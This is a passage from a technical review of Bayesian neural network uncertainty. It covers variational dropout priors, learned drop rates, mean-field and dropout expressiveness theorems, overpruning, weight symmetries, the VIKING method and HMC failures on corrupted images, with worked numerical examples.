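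A second objection concerns the prior in variational Gaussian dropout, which multiplies by Gaussian noise instead of the ones and zeros of standard dropout. This log-uniform prior has a density proportional to 1/|w|, so its total mass is infinite. Bayesians sometimes accept such an "improper" prior if the posterior is proper. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) proves that the posterior is also improper whenever the likelihood is continuous and positive at w = 0, as it is in standard networks.

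The paper's example is a logistic regression with one weight and one observation, x = 1 and y = 1. Near w = 0 the likelihood is about 0.5, so the unnormalised posterior is about 0.5/|w|. The interval from 0.001 to 0.01 contributes 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15, to the integral. The interval from 0.0001 to 0.001 contributes the same amount, as does every further tenfold step towards zero, so the integral is infinite and there is no posterior for q to approximate.

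Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues (2017), in *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise*, found a similar fault when they put a log-uniform prior on the noise that multiplies each unit. With a log-normal q, the KL is infinite for any finite parameters, and the only global optimum is a q that collapses to the prior and carries no information from the data. They fixed this by restricting both distributions to a finite interval, which makes every term finite.

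Another fix is to put the mask in the prior as well as in q. *Sequential Bayesian Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (Jantre, Madireddy and colleagues, 2022) uses a "spike-and-slab" prior, under which a unit's weights are either exactly zero or Gaussian, and a q of the same form. The KL then has two terms: the divergence between the Bernoulli distributions that decide whether the unit is kept, and the ordinary Gaussian divergence multiplied by the probability that q keeps the unit. If q keeps a unit with probability 0.9 and the prior with probability 0.5, the Bernoulli term is only 0.37 nats. The KL is thus infinite only for particular pairings of q and prior, which a modeller can avoid. Jantre and colleagues report better results than their baselines on corrupted CIFAR images, but they also average several networks collected during one training run, so the improvement may not come from the masks.

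### What a fixed drop rate implies

Ian Osband raised a more practical objection in 2016: at a fixed drop rate, the spread does not shrink as data accumulate. One unit is enough to show this. Give it a weight of 2 and a drop rate of 0.1, and divide its output by 0.9 so that the masks leave the average unchanged. For an input x, the output is 2x/0.9 nine times in ten and zero otherwise. The mean is 2x, and the standard deviation is

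2x √(0.1/0.9) = 2x/3

The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.67 at x = 1, and they rise to 6 and 2 at x = 3. The standard deviation is a third of the mean in both cases, whether the unit learned its weight from ten training points or ten million.

With an exact posterior, by contrast, the spread shrinks as the number of training points N grows. Suppose the label noise has variance 1, the prior is very wide and every training input is at x = 1. The spread is again proportional to x, but at x = 1 the standard deviation is 1/√N, which is 0.32 for ten points and 0.0003 for ten million.

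Defenders can reply that training also adjusts the weights, which can make a network less sensitive to its masks. If 100 units with independent masks each supply a hundredth of the output, the standard deviation falls from a third of the mean to a thirtieth. But this reduction comes from the number of units and would be the same with ten training examples. Tuning the drop rate on held-out data does make the spread depend on the data, but only through one number chosen outside the variational objective.

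### Learning the drop rate

Including the rate in the objective is the more principled answer. A coin toss has no gradient with respect to p, so Concrete Dropout, which Gal, Hron and Kendall introduced in 2017, replaces it with a smooth approximation. Caterino, Demianski and colleagues (2026), in *Model-independent calibration of gamma-ray bursts with Bayesian neural networks*, give the formula:

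z = sigmoid( (1/t) [ln p − ln(1 − p) + ln u − ln(1 − u)] )

Here u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature t controls how close z comes to 0 or 1. With p = 0.9 and t = 0.1, z is almost exactly 1 when u = 0.5, 0.5 when u = 0.1, and 0.0006 when u = 0.05. Because z changes smoothly with p, backpropagation can adjust p along with the weights. The user must still choose t and the prior's length scale l, though Caterino and colleagues say that t = 0.1 suits most tasks.

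In the one-unit example, learning the rate makes the spread depend on the amount of data. Hold the mean output at 2, and take a prior so wide that the weight penalty is negligible. Writing d for the drop rate, the terms of the loss that depend on it are

2N d/(1 − d) − H(d)

The first term is the extra error that the masks cause at the N training points. The second comes from the KL and is lowest at a drop rate of one half. The best drop rate is 8.4% with one training point and about two in a billion with ten. With ten points, the standard deviation is 0.005% of the mean, compared with 16% under the exact posterior, so the spread now shrinks far too quickly as data is added. This happens because a mask can only keep or remove the unit, and removing it fits the data so badly that the best drop rate is close to zero.

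Sharing the output among 100 units delays this collapse. The best dropout rate is close to 50% with ten points and falls to 8.4% with 10,000, where the standard deviation is 3% of the mean, six times the exact posterior's 0.5%. By 100,000 points almost no units are dropped, and the spread is again far too narrow. Learning the rate therefore answers Osband's objection but does not guarantee a spread of the right size. The learned rate is also the same for every input, so unfamiliar inputs do not cause more units to drop out.

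Beta-Bernoulli dropout gives the mask a prior of its own. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Network Sparsification with Dependent Variational Beta-Bernoulli Dropout*, let each of K units have its own keep probability π, with a beta(α/K, 1) prior. If α = 10 and K = 100, the prior's average keep probability is about 0.09, so it strongly favours small networks. To approximate the posterior of π they use the Kumaraswamy distribution, which resembles a beta distribution but is easier to sample from in a differentiable way. It has two parameters, a and b, and the KL has a closed form for each unit:

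KL = ((a − α/K)/a)(−γ − ψ(b) − 1/b) + ln(ab/(α/K)) − (b − 1)/b

Here γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the log of the gamma function. With a = 9 and b = 1, the average keep probability rises to 0.9 and the penalty is 3.5 nats.

That penalty covers the whole unit, however many weights it has. With a mean-field Gaussian, a single weight can add more than half as much, as in the earlier example of 1.93 nats. Masks can therefore keep the KL small relative to the fit term, even in a large network. This is partly because the KL does not penalize the precision of the weights, since Lee and colleagues give each weight a single value with ordinary weight decay.

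They aimed to shrink networks, and the method as they use it contributes little to uncertainty. They found that, for prediction, they could replace each random mask with its average, which removes the disagreement between draws. They also propose a version in which the keep probability depends on the layer's input. Such a mask could in principle respond to an unfamiliar input, but they designed it to let units specialise in certain inputs, which would allow a smaller network.

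### Dropping whole layers

Many modern image networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input and passes the sum on. Stochastic depth, a common training technique, randomly skips some of these corrections:

x_{l+1} = x_l + b_l F_l(x_l), where b_l is 1 with probability p_l and 0 otherwise

Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, keep randomly skipping blocks at test time and average the results. Their q is a distribution over the 2^L networks formed by keeping or skipping each of L blocks. They concede that the KL between this discrete q and a Gaussian prior is "ill-posed", and use weight decay as a practical proxy. The objection to the KL term still applies to new methods eight years after the quasi-KL paper.

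Müller and colleagues tested three object detectors on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. For YOLOv8x, stochastic depth had an ECE of 3.5% and MC dropout 6.0%. For RT-DETRx the figures were 7.3% and 8.8%, but for Faster R-CNN stochastic depth was worse, at 24.7% against 21.3%. MC dropout detected objects slightly more accurately with all three. These differences are not firm evidence, because they chose each method's settings on the same images they used for the comparison. The settings included the confidence threshold for counting a detection, which strongly affected the scores.

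The experiments also used COCO-O, which contains similar objects in unfamiliar styles and conditions. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN with MC dropout. Accuracy is mean average precision, where 1 is perfect, and entropy measures how widely the average prediction spreads over the classes.

| Images | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (familiar) | 0.270 | 0.796 |
| Weather | 0.168 | 1.101 |
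| Painting | 0.148 | 1.289 |
| Handmade objects | 0.102 | 1.505 |
| Cartoon | 0.090 | 1.374 |
| Sketch | 0.059 | 1.310 |
| Tattoo | 0.064 | 1.569 |

The detector's entropy rises on every shifted set, so it gives some warning. It does not track how inaccurate the detector is, since accuracy was lowest on sketches but entropy was higher on handmade objects. The other two detectors gave less warning. On tattoos, RT-DETRx lost 69% of its accuracy while its entropy hardly changed. Stochastic depth and MC dropout gave nearly identical results under shift. Müller and colleagues did not run the detectors with the masks off, and an ordinary network's entropy may also rise on unfamiliar images, so it is unclear how much the masks contributed to the rise.

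The method also required extra computation. The detectors needed 12 to 20 passes through the training data to adapt to the random layers, and most of the selected settings used 20 forward passes for each prediction.

### Unit noise as simulated corruption

The best evidence for masks under shift comes from a method with a different justification. In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) multiply the signals entering or leaving each unit by continuous random factors centred near 1. Each weight keeps a single value, and the variational distribution covers only the factors. The KL is finite because this distribution and the prior are both continuous.

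They argue that this noise imitates damage to the input. Blurring a photograph changes the outputs of the first layer, which changes those of the second, and so on. Random factors also change the outputs of every layer, and training forces the network to give the right label despite them. If the change from a blur lies within the range that the noise produced in training, the network should still classify the blurred image correctly.

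To test this, they trained two small CIFAR-10 networks with noise whose standard deviation started at about 0.16 in one and about 0.32 in the other. They then applied 95 real corruptions (19 types at five severities) to a test image. Most mild corruptions moved the final layer's output to a point within the range of both networks' noise, but only the noisier network's range included many of the severe ones. The noisier network also had better log-likelihood on clean images and at every severity.

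The standard ELBO tends to reduce this noise as training proceeds. Trinh and colleagues point out that it fits the noise to the variability of the training data, which need not include any corruption. They therefore add a bonus for entropy:

ELBO + γ H[q], with γ ≥ 0

Here γ is a user-chosen weight, and H[q] is the entropy of the distribution over the random factors. For a Gaussian factor and a loss with constant curvature, the bonus multiplies the best σ by √(1 + γ), so γ = 3 doubles it. The result approximates a "hot" posterior, which is more spread out than the one Bayes' rule gives.

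The main experiments compared this method with SWAG, cSG-HMC (a sampling method) and ASAM (an optimiser that looks for weights around which the loss stays low). On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the node-based ResNet-18 had the best log-likelihood and the fewest errors. Its ECE was worse than the baselines' on clean images but stayed low as the corruption became more severe, while theirs rose quickly. Results on TinyImageNet were similar, but SWAG did best on CIFAR-10. Training took about four times as long as with SWAG (5.0 hours against 1.3 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100) because each training example needed four draws of the noise.

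These results support masks as a way to make networks more robust, but they are weaker evidence for the ELBO. The improvement depended on adding entropy that the ELBO does not call for, and the best amount increased with the severity of the corruption. A user who does not know what shift to expect cannot choose γ accordingly, and too much noise worsens predictions on familiar images. The tests also covered only corruptions, which unit noise may imitate well, and did not include new classes of object or new sources of images.

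### Recalibration in recent applications

Recent applications suggest that the uncertainty masks give often needs correcting before it can be trusted, at least on familiar data. Caterino and colleagues used Concrete Dropout to estimate supernova distances from redshifts, which measure how much cosmic expansion has stretched the supernovae's light. They trained the network on 70% of a catalogue of 1,701 light curves and estimated the uncertainty from 1,000 passes with random masks. They then compared the stated probabilities with how often the true values fell within the predicted ranges.

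The area between the resulting curve and perfect calibration was 0.09. Rescaling all the uncertainties by one factor, fitted on a held-out 15% of the catalogue, reduced this area to 0.02 and cut the average predicted variance from 0.264 to 0.126. The original uncertainties were too wide, even though the network had learned its drop rates. Part of the excess may come from the network's separate noise estimate.

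Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) replaced the usual output layer of a galaxy classifier with one based on the distance between an image's features and a typical example of each class. This reduced the ECE from 0.95% to 0.26%. Adding MC dropout did not improve calibration further, and the ECE rose slightly to 0.33%.

Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, use random masks without a Bayesian interpretation, a prior or a KL term. Citing earlier studies, they describe the epistemic uncertainty from dropout methods as poorly calibrated and unreliable for OOD detection. They first train a network normally, then freeze everything except the final classifier and retrain it with random masks on its weights. After each pass through the data, they adjust the keep probability based on calibration error, measured as the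 gap between the network's average confidence and a scaled-down version of its training accuracy. They report better calibration, including on corrupted images.

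## The case that the approximating distribution is at fault

IVON treats every weight as independent, and dropout links only the weights that leave the same unit. A third group of researchers accepts Bayes' rule and the prior but argues that such simple distributions cannot represent what the posterior implies about unfamiliar inputs. David MacKay took this view in 1992, calling approximations without correlations "no good" for neural networks because the weights are so strongly correlated in the posterior. Farquhar, Smith and Gal quote him in *Liberty or Depth* (2020) but argue the opposite for deep networks.

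### A model with two weights

Take a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and an independent N(0, 1) prior on each weight. The two inputs are equal in every training example, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights. Suppose the data add a precision (inverse variance) of 100 along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and nothing along (1, −1)/√2. The posterior variance is then 1/101 in the first direction and 1, the prior's value, in the second. Each weight on its own has a variance of about 0.5, and the correlation between them is −0.98 because the data tightly constrain their sum.

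The posterior's precision matrix has 51 in each diagonal entry and 50 in the others. For a mean-field Gaussian, the parts of the negative ELBO that depend on the widths are

51σ₁²/2 + 51σ₂²/2 − ln σ₁ − ln σ₂

The minimum is at σ₁² = σ₂² = 1/51, the variance each weight would have if we already knew the other. IVON's formula for σ gives the same value, so the mean-field result is the true optimum and better training cannot improve it.

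| Input | Output variance, exact posterior | Output variance, mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in training | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| (3, −3), shifted | 18 | 0.35 |

On the shifted input, the mean-field standard deviation is 0.59 and the exact one is 4.2. On familiar inputs, the mean-field standard deviation is slightly too large. No choice of widths would correct both errors. If the weights are independent with variances s₁ and s₂, the output variance is s₁ + s₂ at (1, 1) and 9(s₁ + s₂) at (3, −3), so it is always nine times as large at (3, −3). Under the exact posterior, it is 909 times as large.

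This error lowers the ELBO by only 1.6 nats, the KL divergence between the mean-field optimum and the exact posterior. The error would disappear if the data constrained only w₁, because the unconstrained direction would then be that of a single weight, w₂. Mean-field inference fails when the data leave a combination of weights undetermined, as they usually do in a network with more weights than training examples.

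### Uncertainty between clusters

In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove that a similar restriction applies to small neural networks. Their proof covers fully connected networks with a single output and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative signals and pass positive ones unchanged.

Their first theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights. Take two inputs p and q on a line through the origin, and a third input r between them that is closer to the origin than either. Then

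Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)]

If the output's standard deviation is 0.1 at both p and q, it is at most 0.14 at r, however far apart p and q are. The same bound holds on lines that cross one of the planes x_d = 0 at a right angle. The proof does not cover other lines, but Foong and colleagues plotted the variance between randomly chosen points and found similar behaviour.

Their second theorem covers MC dropout when the inputs are never dropped. The output variance is then a convex function of the input, so at any point between p and q it cannot exceed the larger of its values at p and q.

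The proof for dropout is short. The first layer's weights are fixed, so all the randomness comes from the outgoing weights wᵢ, which are independent of one another, and the output bias b. The variance is therefore

Var[f(x)] = Σ Var[wᵢ] · ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + Var[b]

where aᵢ(x) is the signal entering unit i. Each term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises quadratically on the other, which makes it convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Such a function cannot be low at two clusters and high between them. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, and negative ones could cancel the variance at the clusters while leaving it high elsewhere. In the two-weight model, a negative covariance has this effect at (1, 1). With Gaussian weights the first layer is random as well, which adds terms that are not convex but obey the weaker bound of the first theorem.

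The theorems concern only the form of q, so they hold whatever the prior, optimiser or KL weight. They matter only if the exact posterior is more uncertain between clusters than at them. To check this, Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of points. They compared the results with HMC and with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that a Bayesian network approaches as its hidden layers widen and for which exact inference is possible. HMC and the Gaussian process gave almost indistinguishable predictions, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and MC dropout were as confident between the clusters as near the data.

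### Whether depth makes up for independence

Farquhar and colleagues agree that treating weights as independent may be harmful in shallow networks but argue that it matters less as networks get deeper. Users care about the distribution over functions, which can be complicated in a deep network even when the weights are independent.

An example is the two-weight model with an added first layer that computes h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 with almost no randomness, so that the output is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂. If v₁ and v₂ are independent with variances 1/101 and 1, the output variance is 0.020 at (1, 1) and 18 at (3, −3), the same as under the true posterior. This works because the first layer rotates the inputs so that a single weight, v₂, controls the output along the undetermined direction.

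Farquhar and colleagues prove several results of this kind:

- In a linear network with at least three layers of independent weights, the product of the weight matrices can have correlations between every pair of its entries.
- Three such layers can reproduce the matrix-variate Gaussian, a distribution with structured correlations that several richer variational methods use.
- A network with two hidden layers and independent weights can approximate any predictive distribution as closely as one likes, if the second layer is wide enough.

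They extend the first result to nonlinear networks only for activations that are never exactly zero, which excludes ordinary ReLU, though they expect it to hold there too. In experiments with deep convolutional networks, they found no significant difference in performance between a version of SWAG that ignores correlations and one that includes them. Correlations may therefore have little to do with SWAG's advantage over IVON on heavily corrupted images in the tests by Shen and colleagues.

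The argument has practical appeal because representing correlations between weights requires many parameters. A layer that connects 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 weights, and their full covariance matrix has about 50 million distinct entries.

Foong and colleagues similarly prove that networks with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and variance functions on a bounded region, using either independent Gaussian weights or MC dropout. But this shows only that a suitable q exists. Training may still select another q with a higher ELBO. In the rotated model above, setting the standard deviation of the four first-layer weights to 0.01 gives them a KL penalty of about 17 nats under an N(0, 1) prior, roughly ten times mean-field's 1.6-nat shortfall in the original model.

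Foong and colleagues tested whether training finds the good distributions. At 300 points along a line through the two clusters, they divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by that of each approximation. For networks with one or two hidden layers, HMC agreed closely with the Gaussian process, which suggests that both were close to the exact posterior. Mean-field inference and MC dropout were often about ten times too confident between the clusters and somewhat too uncertain at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. They could not check deeper networks against HMC because it was hard to ensure that HMC converged.

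They then started training from a q that already had roughly the right mean and variance at every input. Maximising the ELBO removed the extra uncertainty between the clusters. This result counts against Farquhar and colleagues' remedy, and it complicates the claim that the family alone is at fault. The ELBO measures how close q is to the posterior over weights, and a q can be far from that posterior while still producing the right spread of functions.

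The consequences appeared in a task where the network chose its own training data. Each model started with five examples from a set of 11,934 ship engine measurements, then 50 times added the example it was most uncertain about. If the uncertainty is informative, the test error should be lower than when examples are chosen at random. The table gives root-mean-square errors, scaled so that always predicting the average gives about 1.

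| Model | One hidden layer, chosen | One hidden layer, random | Four hidden layers, chosen | Four hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field network chose no points from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the centre of the data, so it was tested on kinds of input it had never been trained on. With more layers, its choices were no worse than random, but the Gaussian process cut its error by a factor of three. The model and prior therefore contained useful information that the approximations lost.

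These tests evaluate q by its predictions on low-dimensional regression problems. Farquhar and colleagues relied largely on image classification and on the shape of the weight distribution, so both sets of results can be right. But in-distribution accuracy on images is weak evidence about uncertainty away from the data, which the regression experiments measure directly.

### Very wide networks

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) answer the existence argument with a theorem about the best mean-field q. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* considers fully connected networks of any depth, in which every weight has an N(0, 1) prior and each layer divides its output by the square root of its width. The theorem assumes Gaussian label noise of constant variance and an odd activation function with bounded slope, such as tanh. As the width grows without limit on a fixed data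 set, the predictions of the best q converge to those of the prior, whereas the exact posterior converges to that of a Gaussian process, which does fit the data.

For a network with one hidden layer of M units and D inputs, the proof starts from a bound on how far q can move the average output from its prior value:

|E_q[f(x)] − E_p[f(x)]| ≤ (2/3) · √((1 + ‖x‖²/D)/M) · KL(q ‖ p)

For an input of typical size, with ‖x‖²/D = 1, moving the output by 1 therefore requires a KL penalty of at least 1.06√M nats. This is about 11 nats with 100 units, 106 with 10,000 and 1,061 with a million.

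The benefit of moving q away from the prior does not grow in the same way. The KL divergence is zero when q equals the prior, so the KL divergence of the best q cannot exceed its improvement in fit over the prior. For a fixed data set, that improvement has a limit that does not depend on the width. In a wide enough network, fitting the data increases the KL penalty by more than it improves the fit, and with Gaussian noise the KL divergence of the best q falls to zero.

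The activation must be odd so that the average output of each hidden unit is zero under the prior. To change the average prediction, q must then move the weights on both sides of a unit. A ReLU unit has a positive average output, so q only needs to shift each outgoing weight by 1/√M, which adds half a nat in total to the KL penalty at any width. Coker and colleagues use this to construct a data set on which a ReLU network does not revert to the prior. But the average output of the hidden units is the only function q can produce with so small a penalty. In their tests, wider ReLU networks also fitted the data less well, though often without a clear return to the prior.

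The theorem guarantees little for networks of ordinary size. With one hidden layer, its bounds ensure convergence only if the width grows faster than the square of the number of examples, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples. Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose for practical use. On a data set of two points, labeled −1 and +1, the effect appeared at much smaller widths than the bounds require. Above a width of about 1,000, the average predictions were within about 0.01 of the prior's.

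A network that reverts to the prior is too uncertain about familiar inputs, not overconfident, and this makes those inputs hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones. Mean-field inference can therefore produce too much or too little uncertainty, depending on the width of the network and the position of the test input. In *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) find the same imbalance between the fit term and the KL term in very wide two-layer networks. They show that the two terms balance only if one rescales the KL term according to the ratio of examples to units.

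### Overpruning

Networks of ordinary size show a milder version of this problem. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained a mean-field network with 50 tanh units to predict house prices from 13 features. In 39 of the units, the distribution over the outgoing weight was concentrated near zero and the incoming weights had returned to the prior, so only the other 11 units contributed to the predictions.

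The KL penalty encourages this. Giving one outgoing weight a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4 nats to the penalty under an N(0, 1) prior. The unit's 13 incoming weights then have almost no effect on the output, so they can return to the prior, where their KL is zero. If each had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, this removes 25 nats. The outgoing weight must stay close to zero with little variance, because otherwise the random incoming weights would add noise to the output.

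To rule out poor optimisation as the cause, Trippe and Turner generated data from a network of the same design and began training at the true weights. Training still pruned many units, though fewer when there were more data. Pruning more units when data are scarce is wrong, because a small data set should leave high uncertainty about most outgoing weights, not high confidence that they are zero. Pruning also removes uncertainty under shift, since a pruned unit adds almost no disagreement between draws even if an unfamiliar input activates it strongly.

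Their comparison of variational families counts against the view that q is too simple. They tested three Gaussian families on six small regression problems. The simplest gives all weights a fixed amount of noise, chosen on held-out data. Mean-field learns a separate variance for each weight, and the richest family also includes all correlations between weights within a layer. Each family contains the one before it, so the richest can always reach the best ELBO. Yet it predicted worse than mean-field on five of the six problems and about equally well on the other. On the house-price data, the test log-likelihoods were −2.54 for fixed noise, −2.62 for mean-field and −2.89 with correlations.

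Optimisation may be part of the explanation, because Trippe and Turner could not apply their method for reducing gradient noise to the richest family. Fixed noise also makes it impossible to prune a unit. In results from an earlier study, HMC had a better log-likelihood than all three families on four of the six problems. So a more accurate posterior could improve the results, but a somewhat richer Gaussian did not achieve that improvement.

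### Symmetries of the weights

Different settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. Renumbering the 50 hidden units of Trippe and Turner's network leaves its function unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit. The posterior therefore has many identical peaks. If it consists of K separate copies and q matches one of them perfectly, the divergence is ln K. For 50 units, the reorderings account for 148 nats and the sign changes for another 35. This divergence makes the ELBO a poor estimate of the log evidence but does not harm the predictions, which are the same for every copy.

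Continuous symmetries cause more trouble. In the tiny network w₁ · ReLU(w₂x), doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves every output unchanged, so the equivalent settings lie on a curve of constant w₁w₂. A mean-field Gaussian centred at (1, 1) cannot follow this curve. If it is wide enough to include (2, 0.5), it also includes settings near (2, 2), where the output is four times as large. To fit the data, the Gaussian has to be narrow in both weights, which increases its KL penalty.

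Wei and Lau (2023) describe the consequences in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*. They plot the posterior of a two-weight model, a · tanh(bx), and show that it is still far from Gaussian after 5,000 examples. In ordinary statistical models the posterior becomes Gaussian as data accumulate. Here, under the assumptions that the weights are bounded and that some setting gives the true distribution, the shortfall of the best ELBO is approximately

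(λ_vfe − λ) ln n

where n is the number of examples, λ describes the exact posterior and λ_vfe depends on the variational family. If the two coefficients differ by 0.5, going from 1,000 to a million examples increases the shortfall by about 3.5 nats.

The expected prediction error depends on a third coefficient, which generally differs from λ_vfe. A family can therefore have a smaller shortfall and still predict worse, as in Trippe and Turner's comparison. Wei and Lau propose a normalising flow, a flexible family that passes a simple starting distribution through a series of invertible functions. They choose the starting distribution to suit the posterior's shape, and report a better ELBO and lower prediction error than with the usual Gaussian.

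For distribution shift, exact symmetries matter less than weight changes that preserve predictions only on the training inputs. Rescaling w₁ and w₂ doesn't change the prediction for any input, so ignoring this symmetry does not make q overconfident. In the linear example, moving the weights along (1, −1) leaves the training predictions unchanged but greatly changes the prediction at (3, −3), so a q that misses this direction is overconfident there.

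### Spreading q where the training loss is flat

Recent methods look for such directions explicitly. VIKING, the method of Fadel and colleagues, computes the gradient of each training example's loss with respect to the weights and stacks these gradients as the rows of a matrix J. A direction u with Ju = 0 changes no example's loss, at least for small steps. These directions form the kernel of J, and the directions at right angles to them form its image. VIKING gives q one variance for each:

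Σ = σ_ker² P + σ_im² (I − P)

Here P is the projection matrix onto the kernel. The distribution q has only two width parameters, far fewer than a mean-field Gaussian, but it can correlate every weight with every other.

In the two-weight model, the kernel is the direction (1, −1)/√2, and setting σ_ker² = 1 and σ_im² = 1/101 reproduces the exact posterior. A draw starts with random noise, such as ε = (1, 0). Its projection onto the kernel is (0.5, −0.5), and the remainder is (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the projection by σ_ker = 1 and the remainder by σ_im ≈ 0.0995, then adding the results, moves the weights by (0.55, −0.45). This changes the output by 0.10 at (1, 1) and by 3.0 at (3, −3).

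Real networks have too many weights to store P, and the kernel changes whenever the mean of q does. VIKING therefore projects the noise using one minibatch at a time. It carries the result over to the next step and mixes in some fresh noise, so that the old kernel's influence gradually fades. Each projection solves a system of equations in ten iterations, and each iteration needs an extra backward pass through the network.

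An earlier method by Marco Miani, Hrittik Roy and Søren Hauberg (2025) is simpler. It sets σ_im to zero on the assumption that the data contain no noise, so draws differ only in directions that leave the training loss unchanged. It starts from a network trained in the ordinary way and does not optimise an ELBO. On the two-weight model it would give no variance at (1, 1).

### Results on unfamiliar images

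Fadel and colleagues tested both methods on OOD detection. The table gives the AUROC for a small convolutional network with 44,426 weights, trained on either handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). KMNIST contains Japanese characters, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters. Last-layer Laplace fits a Gaussian around the trained weights of the final layer only.

| Method | MNIST vs clothing | MNIST vs KMNIST | MNIST vs EMNIST | Clothing vs MNIST | Clothing vs KMNIST | Clothing vs EMNIST |
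|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.928 | 0.934 | 0.890 | 0.728 | 0.791 | 0.659 |
| IVON | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.801 | 0.867 | 0.739 |
| SWAG | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.916 | 0.685 | 0.655 | 0.751 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.793 | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.699 | 0.824 |
| Kernel only (Miani, Roy and Hauberg) | 0.899 | 0.856 | 0.893 | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.928 |
| VIKING | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.913 | 0.898 | 0.926 | 0.830 |

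VIKING beats IVON by 0.06 to 0.10 when the network is trained on clothing, and by about 0.02 on two of the three tests when it is trained on digits. The kernel-only method does far better than the MAP network on clothing but worse on two of the digit tests. These results support the idea that uncertainty in the flat directions helps with unfamiliar inputs. The benefit is smaller on natural images, where five of the six methods have an AUROC between 0.778 and 0.805 in separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

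The comparison warrants caution. Fadel and colleagues ran VIKING and IVON themselves and took the other OOD figures from the earlier paper. Their IVON network reached 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas Shen and colleagues reached 92.7% with a network of about the same size, so the IVON baseline was probably well below its best. Some of their calibration figures also can't be ECE as usually defined, because ECE cannot exceed the error rate plus the gap between average confidence and 100%. For SWAG on MNIST, with accuracy and confidence both at 98.2%, the limit is 3.6%, but the reported value is 78.8%. VIKING's MNIST figure of 9.6% is also above its limit of 1.7%.

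The negative log-likelihood is a safer guide to in-distribution performance. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.407 for VIKING, 0.536 for the MAP network and 0.406 for last-layer Laplace, which models only a small part of the network. In a separate test, five-network ensembles were more accurate than VIKING (91.9% against 87.7%) but had a worse negative log-likelihood, 0.486.

None of these experiments tests corrupted images or any other shift where the correct labels are still known, so they cannot show whether VIKING's confidence falls with its accuracy. The OOD comparison also omits deep ensembles. The claim that a richer q helps under shift therefore rests on small regression problems, where the richer q does well, and on detecting OOD images with small networks, where the benefit varies with the data set.

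VIKING's success is also weak support for the standard objective with a better q. Fadel and colleagues found that the KL term often dominated training, and reduced its weight to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for the four main image data sets. They also set the prior's variance equal to σ_ker² and learned the two together, instead of fixing the prior.

Learning the prior's width matters most in directions that the data don't constrain. In the two-weight model, the exact variance of 18 at (3, −3) comes entirely from the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 1, the exact variance would be 0.18. Under VIKING's rule, with the KL term at full weight, it would be about 36 if the trained weights were (1, 1) and about 0.5 if they were (0.1, 0.1), though the data don't constrain this direction in either case. A richer q can preserve the prior's uncertainty at a shifted input more faithfully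 than mean-field can, but that uncertainty will be the wrong size if the prior is poorly chosen. Izmailov and colleagues found that even HMC lost accuracy on corrupted images.

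## The case that the fixed prior is at fault

A richer q improves uncertainty only if the posterior it approximates has reliable uncertainty itself. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by replacing variational inference with HMC, which removes most of the error due to the optimiser and the variational family. Their networks were better than conventionally trained ones at classifying images like those they were trained on, but often much worse on corrupted images. Critics of the fixed prior conclude that the model itself is at fault, and that crude approximations had been hiding the problem.

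### Exact inference on corrupted images

The best-known example is a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. On clean test images, averaging over HMC samples was more accurate than the MAP solution by more than 5 percentage points. Under the heaviest pixelation, a person can still recognise the images, but HMC's accuracy was only 44%, compared with 69% for MAP.

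Izmailov and colleagues then looked for the cause in smaller networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. HMC performed best on digits that had been rotated, shifted or rescaled. On digits with added fog or altered brightness, a convolutional HMC network with a heavy-tailed Laplace prior did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the convolutional HMC networks were nearly 20 points less accurate than MAP. However, when the CIFAR-10 networks classified images from STL-10, HMC outperformed MAP but not the ensemble.

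Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,200 raised a fully connected network's accuracy on the brightness corruption only from 22.3% to 23.4%, so a shortage of samples does not explain the failure. A poorly tuned prior is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers searched over prior widths and reported the best.

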